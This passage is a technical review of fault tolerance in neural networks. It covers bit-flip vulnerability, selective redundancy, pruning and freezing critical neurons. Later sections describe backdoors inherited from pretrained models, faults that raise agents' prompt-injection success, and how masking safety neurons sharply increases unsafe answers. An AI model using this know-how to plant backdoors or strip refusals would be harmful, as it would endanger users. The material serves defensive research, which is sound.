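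Keeping two extra copies of every weight adds 200 percent to storage. Protecting only 10 percent of the weights this way adds about 20 percent, but the owner then has to choose which weights to protect. One extra copy takes less storage, but a mismatch reveals an error without identifying the correct copy. *Silent Blindness* (2026), which deals with small malware detectors built into hardware, puts the extra chip area at about 2.3 times that of the protected unit for triplication and 1.15 times for duplication.

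A checksum can protect a calculation without a second copy. For a matrix multiplication Y = AW, adding up the rows of A and multiplying the result by W should give the sum of the rows of Y. For example, multiplying inputs of 2 and 3 by a weight of 4 gives 8 and 12, which add up to 20, and (2 + 3) × 4 is also 20. If a fault turns the 12 into 76, the totals no longer match. This check can't detect a weight that was already wrong in memory, because both totals use it.

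Many memories protect stored values with error-correcting codes (ECC), extra bits that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit in a block of data. *ReaLM* (2025), which studies faults in language models, therefore assumes ECC handles memory errors and considers only errors in computation. But not all chips have full ECC, and the usual kind can't repair two flipped bits in the same block.

### Why an unimportant weight can be dangerous

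A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. Its value is

±(1 + fraction) × 2ᴱ⁻¹²⁷

where E is the whole number that the exponent bits spell out. The weight 0.05 from the four-neuron example is 1.6 × 2⁻⁵, so E is 122, or 01111010 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits raises E to 250 and the weight to 1.6 × 2¹²³, or about 1.7 × 10³⁷.

The table shows the same flip in each of the four connections. Without a flip, the target is 14.55. The last column assumes that the hardware keeps every weight between -2 and 2.

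| Input | Weight | Weight after the flip | Target after the flip | Target with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ = 5.1 | 2 | 0 | 4.35 | 4.35 |
| h₂ = 4 | 1 | ∞ | ∞ | 18.55 |
| h₃ = 0 | −1 | −∞ | undefined | 14.55 |
| h₄ = 7 | 0.05 | 1.7 × 10³⁷ | 1.2 × 10³⁸ | 28.2 |

The connection from h₁ carries 70 percent of the target's value, but flipping the top exponent bit of its weight does the least damage. That bit is already 1, so the flip sets the weight to zero. The bit is 0 in any weight smaller than 2. Most trained weights are much smaller than that, so flipping this bit can make almost any weight in a network enormous.

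A dependency trace measures influence at normal values, while a fault analysis must also ask how far a value can move. The vulnerability of part k is its expected damage,

Vₖ = Σ P(f) × D(f), summed over the faults f that can occur in k

where P(f) is the probability of a fault and D(f) is the damage it does. Importance scores estimate something like D(f) for one particular change, such as setting a neuron to zero.

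In *TreeFI*, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on values in a trained image classifier. When they flipped a fixed bit in the activations of one layer, accuracy hardly changed for some starting values but dropped sharply for others.

Capping values removes the most extreme cases. *HarDNN* (Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that a simple check for out-of-range values prevents many of the worst errors. Even with the cap, the connection from h₄ is still the most dangerous of the four, because its weight can rise a long way and its input is large.

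Ranking by weight size would put that connection last. Chen and colleagues found that many large weights hardly affect accuracy, and they add that nobody has verified whether an attacker gains most by corrupting the largest ones.

### Choosing weights by relevance

*Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (Soroush, Shirazi and Raji, 2025) scores each weight with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output's value among earlier parts of the network. It then triplicates the 1 percent of weights with the highest scores.

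With this protection, AlexNet lost at most 2 percent of its accuracy on handwritten digits at the fault rates tested. Tripling the largest 1 percent of weights instead let accuracy fall below 30 percent, and tripling a random 1 percent let it fall further. LRP also did best for VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

They also compared the memory needed to keep the accuracy loss within 5 percent at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁴.

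| Weights to triple | Extra storage, AlexNet | Extra storage, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 200% | 200% |
| The largest | 21% | 16% |
| The highest LRP scores | 1% | 1% |

The last row seems to count the selected weights rather than the copies, since two extra copies of 1 percent of the weights would add 2 percent. That would still be a very small overhead.

However, the results are hard to explain if faults hit weights at random. Storing three copies of 1 percent of the weights would then correct only about 1 percent of the faults. The printed algorithm flips bits only in the weights that LRP selected. If the comparison used those faults for every method, LRP's selection covered all the faulty weights and the other selections missed most of them. But Soroush and colleagues describe the faults in the memory comparison as random, so it's unclear which procedure they followed.

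The algorithm also always flips the second-highest exponent bit. In almost any weight smaller than 2, this bit is 1, so the flip divides the weight by 2⁶⁴ and in effect deletes it. LRP scores are well suited to predicting the effect of deletion. The experiment may therefore provide little evidence about flips that make a small weight enormous.

In separate tests, flipping bits in the weights with high LRP scores did more damage than flipping them in the largest weights or in random ones. This is reasonable evidence that LRP finds important weights, but the case for protecting only 1 percent of them is weak.

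### Choosing neurons by gradient

Many devices store numbers as 8-bit integers, which limits how much a bit flip can change them. Flipping the highest bit always changes the number by 128 steps, and flipping the lowest bit changes it by one. Bit flips can therefore change neurons with the same step size by the same amounts, so the gradient is a more plausible guide to vulnerability than it is with floating-point numbers.

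Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Layer Optimization for Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning*, designed a chip that gives important neurons extra protection against hardware faults. They add up the absolute gradients of each neuron over a dataset and treat the top 5 percent of neurons as important. Their design triples the circuits that compute the highest bit of every neuron. For important neurons, a separate unit repeats the calculation with the highest two or three bits protected.

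They tested 8-bit versions of VGG16 and ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and searched for the smallest chip that kept enough accuracy.

| Bit error rate | Protected bits, important neurons | Protected bits, other neurons | Required accuracy, VGG16 (originally 72.95%) | Required accuracy, ResNet50 (originally 75.96%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 1 | 70.8% | 73.7% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 | 1 | 69.3% | 72.2% |

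The design met these requirements. It added at most 5 percent to the chip area when the accuracy requirement was modest, but could add more than 40 percent when the requirement was strict. Tripling whole layers instead added little or no area but nearly doubled the running time.

The gradient ranking may not have contributed much, as choosing which bits to protect seems to have mattered more than choosing which neurons. Zhang, Liu and colleagues didn't test protecting a random 5 percent of neurons for comparison. When they protected more bits, the share of important neurons had very little effect on accuracy. Designs that protected the same number of high bits in every neuron, without any ranking, were on or very close to the best trade-off between area and accuracy.

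### Measuring vulnerability by fault injection

Fault injection measures damage directly. A program changes a value on purpose, runs the network and records what happens. Mahmoud and colleagues did this for 11 image classifiers, one feature map (the activations from one filter) at a time. They define a map's vulnerability as

V = (its share of the network's multiplications) × (the share of injected faults that change the label)

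The first factor is there because a map that takes more computation is more likely to suffer a fault.

Most faults leave the classifier's label unchanged, so counting changed labels takes many injections. The average absolute change in the loss gave a usable ranking much sooner, because it also registers faults that only make the classifier less confident. For ResNet50, 256 injections per map gave almost the same result as 2,048.

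The method protects the most vulnerable feature maps by computing them twice. For SqueezeNet, a compact classifier, this covers 90 percent of the harmful errors with less than 30 percent more computation. The duplicate only detects an error, so the system still has to respond, for example by running the image again. The 90 percent figure is therefore the share of harmful errors covered, not the accuracy recovered.

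They rank maps by V, which isn't the most efficient order. Duplicating a map adds computation in proportion to the first factor of V, so the coverage per unit of added computation depends only on the second factor. Suppose map A takes 10 percent of the computation and 4 percent of its faults change the label, while five smaller maps each take 2 percent of the computation and 10 percent of their faults change the label. A ranks first because its V is 0.004 and each small map's is 0.002, but duplicating all five small maps would take the same computation as duplicating A and cover 0.010.

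### How the rankings compare

Mahmoud and colleagues also ranked the maps with six scores that use activations or gradients instead of fault injection. They measured the average distance between each ranking's cumulative vulnerability curve and the one they obtained by injecting faults on separate images. The distance was 0.004 for injection with the loss measure and 0.067 for the average gradient, the best of the six scores. An average gap of nearly 7 percentage points in coverage may be acceptable given the time saved. For ResNet50, injection took 35.5 hours and gradients took 2.5 hours. For GoogLeNet, injection took 8.2 hours and gradients took about 5 minutes.

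The injected values always stayed within the normal range of activations or of 8-bit integers. This favours gradients, and the comparison doesn't show how well they would work with floating-point weights that can reach 10³⁷.

| | LRP | Gradient | Fault injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Soroush and colleagues | Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Mahmoud and colleagues |
| Selection | Top 1% of weights | Top 5% of neurons, plus the highest bit of all others | Most vulnerable feature maps |
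| Faults | Bit error rate of 10⁻⁴ | Bit error rates of 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ | One wrong activation per run |
| Extra cost | 1% storage (probably 2%) | Under 5% to over 40% chip area | Under 30% computation for SqueezeNet |
| Result | At most 2% accuracy loss | At least 97% and 95% of original accuracy | 90% of harmful errors covered |
| Tested against | Weight size and random choice | Whole layers, or the same bits in all neurons | Activation and gradient scores |

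The three complete methods were not tested against each other, and their overheads are measured in different units. There still seems to be no comparison of relevance, gradients and injection on the same network with the same faults and budget, and no test of NNSlicer's trace for choosing what to protect.

### Vulnerability depends on the input

Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, found that some images are far more sensitive to faults than others, even when the faults are spread at random over the whole network. Ranking neurons by their average effect over a dataset hides this. Suppose a fault in neuron A changes the label of 2 percent of all images, while a fault in neuron B changes the label of 30 percent of night-time images, which make up 5 percent of the dataset, and has no effect on the rest. B's average is 1.5 percent,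 so it ranks below A, although a fault in B is much more dangerous at night.

Xue and colleagues therefore choose the protection for each input while the system is running. They inject faults and label the inputs and layers with above-average damage as vulnerable. They then train a small network to predict these labels, and the system applies strict checksums only where that network predicts vulnerability.

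Across five combinations of model and dataset, this took 42 percent fewer extra operations on average than protecting a fixed set of layers, with no loss of protection. With one fault per run, the saving for AlexNet was about 4 percent on CIFAR-10 but 82 percent on a set of aerial images. Total running time fell by only 3 to 6 percent compared with protecting everything, because the checksums took little time to begin with.

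An owner without such a predictor can rank parts separately for each important group of inputs. A dependency trace can also rank parts for one group, such as night-time images, if the slicing criterion contains only inputs from that group.

### Setting and testing a protection budget

The number of injections depends on how precise the estimate has to be. To estimate a share p to within ±e at 95 percent confidence, an engineer needs about

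n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

injections. If about 5 percent of faults change the label, an error of ±2 percentage points takes 457 injections. If p is unknown, the safe assumption is 0.5, which takes 2,401. Xue and colleagues calculated minimums of 343 to 963 for their models and repeated every experiment 1,000 times. Scoring each part separately takes far more. AlexNet has 1,152 feature maps, so 457 injections in each would mean about 526,000 runs.

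Bires and colleagues reduce this number by grouping values that a given flip would change by a similar amount. They put more injections into groups that are common and whose effect is hard to predict. Compared with an earlier sampling method, this took on average 45 times fewer injections for activations and 11 times fewer for weights. An owner could then proceed as follows:

1. Specify the faults, including whether they affect memory or computation, how often they occur, how many bits they flip and which of them ECC already repairs.
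2. Decide what counts as damage. For random faults, average damage is a sensible measure. If an attacker can choose the fault, the worst remaining fault matters more.
3. Cap values at their normal range if the hardware allows it, and measure the damage that remains.
4. Use gradients or a trace for a first ranking. Inject faults into the highest-ranked parts and into a random sample of the others, in case the ranking has missed something.
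5. Divide each part's measured damage by the cost of protecting it, and protect the parts with the highest ratios until the budget runs out.
6. Inject new faults into the whole protected model, including the copies, while it processes new inputs. Compare the result with no protection and with a random selection that costs the same.
7. Repeat this with smaller and larger budgets, and stop where more protection brings little improvement.

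*Silent Blindness* gives an example of such a stopping point. Its recommended detector is a decision tree, and the worst single fault lowered the share of malware it caught by 60.1 percentage points. Devoting 35 percent of the detector's area to protection reduced this loss to 3.3 points, and devoting more area barely reduced it further.

### Faults in language models

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in three language models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters. Averaged over the models, accuracy on 13 tasks fell by at most about 5 percentage points. The size of the drop depended heavily on the bit's position. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit number lowered one model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 84 to 63 percent, while flips in other positions left it above 80 percent.

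The number format matters for the same reason. In the standard 16-bit format, flipping that bit turns 0.05 into about 3,277. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with as many exponent bits as a 32-bit number, the same flip gives about 10³⁷ again. Huang and colleagues found that models recovered best with integers and worst with bfloat16.

In the last block of each model, faults did the most damage in the down-projection, the matrix that turns an MLP's hidden activations into its output. Qin and colleagues also found most of their critical neurons there. Huang and colleagues suggest that the down-projection concentrates errors because it shrinks a long list of activations to a shorter one. Another possible reason is that its errors go straight into the residual stream.

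They then used checksums to protect only the matrices that don't lengthen the list of activations. These account for about 31 percent of the matrix computation, and protecting them prevented 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy loss from faults. This simple rule needs no scores for individual neurons. They didn't compare it with protecting a different 31 percent, so it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from the choice of matrices.

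Mixture-of-experts models have a component that takes even less storage to protect. These models use only some of their parts, called experts, for each token, so many faulty weights have no effect. However, a single fault in the router, which picks the experts, can severely damage the output. The router has less than 0.1 percent of the parameters, so keeping three copies of it would add less than 0.2 percent to storage.

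Critical weights can also be easier to protect if they are close together. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) reports that in transformers with one-bit weights, the critical 10 percent in the attention layers are mostly in a few heads. Reordering the rows and columns of the weight matrices consistently doesn't change what a transformer computes, so an engineer can gather the critical weights in one protected area of memory. In *BitFlipScope*, Karamat (2025) instead looks for the damaged region after a fault. He compares activations with those of a clean copy or, if there is none, tests how sensitive the loss is to each region.

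Accuracy can be too narrow a measure of damage for agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped two bits in one random weight per run. On a benchmark of smart-home commands, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 75.6 to 71.4 percent, while its average output length rose by 51 percent. Most of the extra output came from runs where the model repeated a single token until it reached its limit.

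On average, the faults hardly changed how often agents obeyed malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. But Rubey and colleagues took one fault that had caused such a failure and tested it on the whole benchmark. The attacks' success rate rose from 31 to 43 percent, while the agent's success at ordinary tasks went from 56 to 58 percent. Ranking weights by their effect on task accuracy would have classed this weight as harmless, so an owner concerned about such attacks has to count successful ones as damage in step 2.

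## Choosing what to preserve when a model is pruned or retrained

Owners may prune a model to fit a smaller device, round its weights to save memory, or retrain it on new data, and each of these changes can damage behaviour they want to keep. To protect that behaviour, they can exempt some neurons from pruning, store those neurons' weights at higher precision, or freeze them (leave their weights unchanged during training). They can also train only a few chosen neurons and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

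NNSlicer's pruning test used the first approach, keeping the connections that mattered most to a few chosen classes. The methods below use simpler scores than a backward trace.

### How NeuSemSlice selects neurons

Zhou, Li and colleagues designed *NeuSemSlice* to find a classifier's critical neurons once and then use them for pruning, repair and adding new classes. They first tested whether a single ranking of neurons could serve all classes in VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Setting the top 10 percent of neurons in that ranking to zero left accuracy between 26 and 51 percent, depending on the score used to rank them. When they ranked neurons separately for each class, removing a class's top 10 percent cut accuracy on that class almost to zero with four of the five scores.

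The classes also needed different numbers of neurons. When the researchers removed only the second tenth of the ranking, accuracy was 82 percent on one class and zero on another. A fixed share would therefore keep too many neurons for some classes and too few for others, so NeuSemSlice sets the cut-off separately for each class and layer:

1. Score every neuron in the layer on images of one class, and sort the neurons by score.
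2. Select the top few and measure how similar their activations are to those of the whole layer.
3. Add the next few until the similarity exceeds a threshold Θ, which ranged from 0.90 to 0.99 in the tests.
4. Repeat this for every class and layer.
5. Treat a neuron as critical if at least one class needs it.

To measure similarity, the program builds a table M for the whole layer, with one entry for each pair of images:

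M[a, b] = f(xₐ) · f(x_b)

Here f(x) is the list of activations on image x, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A second table, M_S, uses only the selected neurons. The similarity is

(M_S · M) / (‖M_S‖ × ‖M‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For example, suppose a layer's three neurons have activations of 3, 1 and 1 on one image and 1, 3 and 1 on another. The first neuron alone has a similarity of 0.82 to the layer. Adding the second raises this to 0.9997, so with Θ = 0.95 the program keeps these two and drops the third.

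The formula can give a neuron a high similarity to the layer even when the neuron doesn't distinguish the images. If the third neuron is 10 on both images instead of 1, its similarity to the layer is 0.9998 alone. If it were ranked first, the search would end there and drop the two neurons that do distinguish the images. Subtracting each neuron's average over the images first would prevent this. The measure's name, centred kernel alignment, implies such a step, but the printed formula omits it.

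The algorithm keeps the union of the neurons selected for each class and uses similarity only to set the cut-off, although the abstract describes merging neurons across classes by similarity. If ten classes each selected an unrelated 20 percent of the neurons, the union would keep 89 percent. All the tests used ten classes or fewer, so it's unclear how much the method could prune from a classifier with 1,000 classes.

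### Which of the five scores did best

NeuSemSlice works with any score. Zhou and colleagues compared average activation, activation variance, a combination of the two (the "ensemble"), DeepLIFT and the first-order Taylor score. The accuracy figures below come from the VGG16 test, and the times are for scoring a small network on handwritten digits.

| Score | Accuracy on a class without its top 10% of neurons | Seconds to compute |
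|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.00% | 5.4 |
| Variance | 0.09% | 5.5 |
| Ensemble | 0.00% | 5.6 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.30% | 30.9 |
| Taylor | 11.80% | 6.2 |

Average activation and the ensemble were best at finding neurons whose removal does the most damage. For pruning, the score also has to identify neurons the network can lose, and here DeepLIFT and Taylor did best overall. Eswar and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models, where mean activation identified critical rows but not dispensable ones.

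The results are for individual networks, with no average margin between the scores. Pruning 66 percent of AlexNet's parameters with Taylor lowered its accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and pruning 25 percent of VGG19's lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points. On VGG16, DeepLIFT and Taylor both kept the accuracy loss within 2 points, but at only about 10 percent compression. The five scores performed similarly on small fully connected networks and on ResNet101. Taylor seems the better default because it is about five times as fast as DeepLIFT and no less accurate overall.

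The flexible cut-off mattered more than the choice of score. At 50 percent compression with the Taylor score, AlexNet kept 89 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 23 percent when every layer kept the same share of neurons from a single ranking, and to 12 percent when every class kept the same share from its own ranking. Some of this advantage may come from which layers were cut. One fully connected layer holds 88 percent of AlexNet's parameters, so a method that can cut this layer more heavily can halve the network while leaving the other layers almost intact. Removing random neurons from the same layers as a control would have tested this explanation.

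### Pruning, repairing and extending a model

Zhou and colleagues deleted the non-critical neurons and then ran four standard pruning methods that remove individual weights. This gave a modest gain over using the standard methods alone. Average compression rose from 37.3 to 40.3 percent, and the number of pruning rounds fell from 8.7 to 7.5. Accuracy usually stayed about the same or rose slightly.

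To repair the networks, the researchers retrained only the critical neurons. They argue that doctored images fool a classifier mainly through these neurons, so retraining them should fix the errors. With 1,000 doctored images, this meant training 61 percent of the parameters on average. Accuracy was 0.67 points higher than after training the whole network, but the time saved was only about 6 percent. The repair also failed to protect the networks against new attacks. When the researchers generated another 1,000 images with the stronger of their two attacks, the three repaired CIFAR-10 networks classified at most 1.4 percent of them correctly, and training every parameter did little better.

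Adding new classes is the clearest test of freezing neurons. Zhou and colleagues trained each network on five classes (task A), froze the neurons critical to those classes, and trained the other neurons on five new classes (task B). They compared this with ordinary retraining and with replay, which mixes some of the old images into the new training data.

| Method | VGG16, task A | VGG16, task B | ResNet101, task A | ResNet101, task B |
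|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning task B | 92.5% | 0% | 96.9% | 0% |
| Ordinary retraining | 0% | 90.8% | 0% | 85.9% |
| Replay of 10% of old images | 62.8% | 90.1% | 39.4% | 84.7% |
| Replay of all old images | 87.0% | 88.3% | 84.1% | 90.2% |
| Frozen critical neurons | 85.8% | 87.0% | 97.1% | 82.5% |
| Frozen critical neurons and 10% replay | 91.4% | 86.0% | 98.5% | 81.5% |

Across six combinations of network and dataset, freezing limited the average drop in accuracy on task A to 2.8 percentage points without using any old images. Accuracy on task B was 1.6 points lower than with ordinary retraining.

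However, the comparison may favour freezing. NeuSemSlice uses only the frozen parameters to classify task A images and the remaining ones for task B, so it needs a task label for each image. The retrained networks apparently had no such labels. Four of them scored exactly zero on task A, although guessing among that task's five classes would be right about a fifth of the time. This suggests that they could answer with any of the ten classes.

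The replay results also don't quite fit this description. Replay raised VGG16's accuracy on task A from 85.8 to 91.4 percent, even though it can change only the parameters that aren't frozen. If task A depended only on the frozen parameters, its accuracy shouldn't have changed. Perhaps some trainable part of the network, such as the output layer, still helped to classify the old images.

### Keeping useful weights and dropping inherited defects

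Sometimes an owner wants to preserve only part of what a model has learned. A company that starts from a public pre-trained model also inherits its defects. One such defect is a backdoor, a hidden response trained into the model that makes it misclassify any input containing a certain trigger. Another is a weakness to doctored inputs, which attackers can design using the public model and then try on the company's version.

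ReMoS, the second slicing method by the researchers behind NNSlicer, tries to keep the weights that a new task needs and discard those that might carry defects:

1. Run the new task's data through the pre-trained model. For each neuron, count the samples on which its activation exceeds a threshold.
2. Give each weight a coverage count, which is the sum of the counts for the two neurons it connects.
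3. Rank all the weights by coverage and again by absolute size, with the smallest value first in each ranking.
4. Subtract the size rank from the coverage rank.
5. Keep the weights with the highest results and set the others to zero.
6. Train the whole model on the new data, including the weights set to zero.

The table applies this to four weights.

| Weight | Coverage count | Coverage rank | Size | Size rank | Score |
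|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 4 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 800 | 3 | 2.0 | 4 | −1 |
| C | 300 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 3 | −2 |

If ReMoS keeps half of the weights, it keeps A and C. It drops B because B is large, even though the new task often uses both of the neurons it connects. Zhang and colleagues reason that large weights hold more of the original model's knowledge, including its defects, and that training can restore whatever the new task needs. Step 6 can change the kept weights too.

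ReMoS was tested on two image classifiers and two language models. The inheritance rate is the share of attacks prepared on the original model that also fool the new one. The last two columns compare ReMoS with ordinary fine-tuning, which starts from all the original weights.

| Defect | Inheritance rate with fine-tuning | Reduction with ReMoS | Accuracy relative to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
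| Images doctored to mislead the second-last layer | 58% | 75–78% | Over 98% |
| Images doctored to activate many neurons | 53% | 63% | Over 98% |
| Backdoor in an image classifier | 73% | 86% | Over 98% |
| Doctored text | 80% | 40% | 99% |
| Language model backdoor, from poisoned training data | 97% | 50% | 97% |
| Language model backdoor, from altered weights | 98% | 61% | 97% |

Training an image classifier from scratch also avoided most inherited defects, but it reached only 58 percent of fine-tuning's accuracy. ReMoS is therefore a much better trade-off for a company with little data. Selecting the weights takes a few minutes, and training takes about as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

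Some failures don't show in the averages. In one test with RoBERTa, a language model trained to classify film reviews, the altered-weights backdoor still worked on 86 percent of the inputs, compared with 97 percent after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't access the new model, so these results don't cover attacks designed for it.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments support the idea that large weights carry defects. Deleting small weights barely reduced the inheritance rate for image classifiers, and slightly increased it for the first type of doctored image. It's less clear whether the coverage count helps, because they didn't try resetting the same number of weights without it, choosing either the largest weights or random ones. Like other activation scores, the count also doesn't measure whether a neuron affects the answer.

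### Training only the safety neurons

Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, looked for neurons that help a model to refuse harmful requests. They used three models that accept both images and text and scored the hidden neurons of each MLP:

score = ‖average activation × outgoing weights‖

The bars denote the length of the resulting vector. If a neuron has an average activation of 4 and outgoing weights of 0.3 and 0.4, it adds 1.2 and 1.6 to the residual stream, and its score is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2. Shi and colleagues selected the top 3 percent of neurons in each layer on harmful requests and excluded any that were also in the top 3 percent on harmless ones.

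They use this score instead of gradients because it needs no target response or training loss. They also argue that gradients can be noisy and unstable, and that their score is easier to compare across languages, datasets and types of input. They didn't test a gradient score to check these arguments.

Scoring neurons without a target also has a drawback. The score measures how much a neuron adds to the residual stream, one step downstream, so it can't distinguish a neuron that promotes refusal from one that promotes compliance, or from one whose output later layers don't use. A dependency trace or a gradient from the refusal output would follow the neuron's effect through those layers.

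During scoring, a prompt described the input as harmful and instructed the model to refuse. If the harmless inputs came without this prompt, some of the selected neurons may respond to the instruction rather than to harm in the input.

Shi and colleagues tested the neurons by masking them and by training only them. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over ten languages. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

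| Change to the model | Attack success, harm mainly in the image | Attack success, harm mainly in the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 19.6% |
| Mask random neurons | 26.1% | 20.7% |
| Mask safety neurons | 51.2% | 58.4% |
| Train random neurons | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| Train safety neurons | 6.2% | 5.5% |
| Train with ordinary LoRA | 7.2% | 6.9% |

The random neurons came from the same layers as the safety neurons. Masking the safety neurons made the model much less safe but barely affected its scores on mathematics and image questions. This is good evidence that the model's existing refusals depend on those neurons.

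The case for training these particular neurons is weaker, because training randomly chosen neurons gave 94 percent as much improvement on image-based requests and 87 percent as much on text-based ones. Most of the benefit therefore came from the training examples rather than the choice of neurons.

Selective training may preserve other abilities better than ordinary LoRA does. LoRA cut LLaVA's score on image questions from 47.1 to 30.0, while training only the safety neurons raised it to 51.0. But LoRA did no harm on Qwen. Selective training changed 0.03 percent of the parameters and LoRA changed 0.11 percent, so the difference on LLaVA may come from changing fewer parameters rather than from which neurons were trained. Shi and colleagues trained random neurons in some models, but they don't report these scores for them, which would have separated the two explanations.

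### Keeping selected weights at high precision

Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits, which moves each weight to the nearest value that the smaller format allows. An owner can keep the most sensitive weights in the original format. If a share s of the weights stays at 16 bits and the rest go to 3 bits, the average is

3 + 13s

bits per weight, plus some storage to record which weights are which. Keeping 1 percent costs 0.13 extra bits per weight, and keeping 10 percent costs 1.3.

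The weights most worth leaving unrounded may not be the ones that would do the most damage if deleted. The first-order Taylor score can estimate the damage from rounding a weight if the replacement value is the rounded weight instead of zero. If the format allows only multiples of 0.25, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 10 is unchanged by rounding, while a weight of 0.35 with a gradient of 4 is rounded to 0.25, for an estimated effect of 0.4. It is therefore more useful to leave the second weight unrounded, although deleting the first would have a larger estimated effect (5 compared with 1.4).

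*Task-Circuit Quantization* (2025) applies knowledge localisation, the search for where a model holds particular knowledge, to compression. *PAHQ* (2025) also uses mixed precision, but to speed up the search for circuits. The search tests one connection at a time, and its result depends mainly on the precision of that connection's activations. PAHQ therefore keeps the component under test at high precision and runs the rest of the model at low precision. Mixed precision usually requires extensive calibration to find the important components, but here the component that needs high precision is always the one being tested.

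### When the protected neurons survive but the behaviour changes

Freezing a neuron fixes its weights but not its activation, which also depends on its inputs. Suppose a frozen neuron computes 2a + 0.1b, with a = 3 and b = 1, so its activation is 6.1. The second input contributes only 0.1, so a trace would drop it and the neuron that produces b would not be frozen. If retraining then raises b to 40, the frozen neuron's activation rises to 10.

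Retraining layers that a network can mostly do without may still do a lot of damage. DeepArc, an earlier method that Zhou and colleagues used for comparison, treats layers as redundant if their activations are very similar to those of a neighbouring layer. Removing such layers from ResNet101 left its accuracy at 85 percent. But when Zhou and colleagues trained only these layers on new classes, accuracy on the old classes fell from 96.9 to 46.7 percent, and the network learned none of the new ones. The other layers had not changed, but they were receiving different inputs.

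An owner can prevent this by cutting the connections that run from trainable neurons into frozen ones. The frozen part then computes the same function however the rest changes, but it loses the many small contributions those connections carried, so the owner should measure the effect of losing them before retraining.

A test that removes neurons one at a time misses those that duplicate each other, so an owner who relies on it may leave every copy unprotected. Retraining could then change all the copies at once. Eswar and colleagues found that largely different sets of rows can control the same refusals, which suggests that language models have similar redundancy.

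In experiments by Shi and colleagues, training random neurons made Qwen almost as safe as training the selected safety neurons. Training on harmful examples might therefore also make Qwen unsafe through other neurons, even if the safety neurons are frozen. Shi and colleagues didn't test this. An owner who relies on frozen neurons to preserve refusals would need to test it first, with an equal number of random neurons from the same layers frozen as a control.
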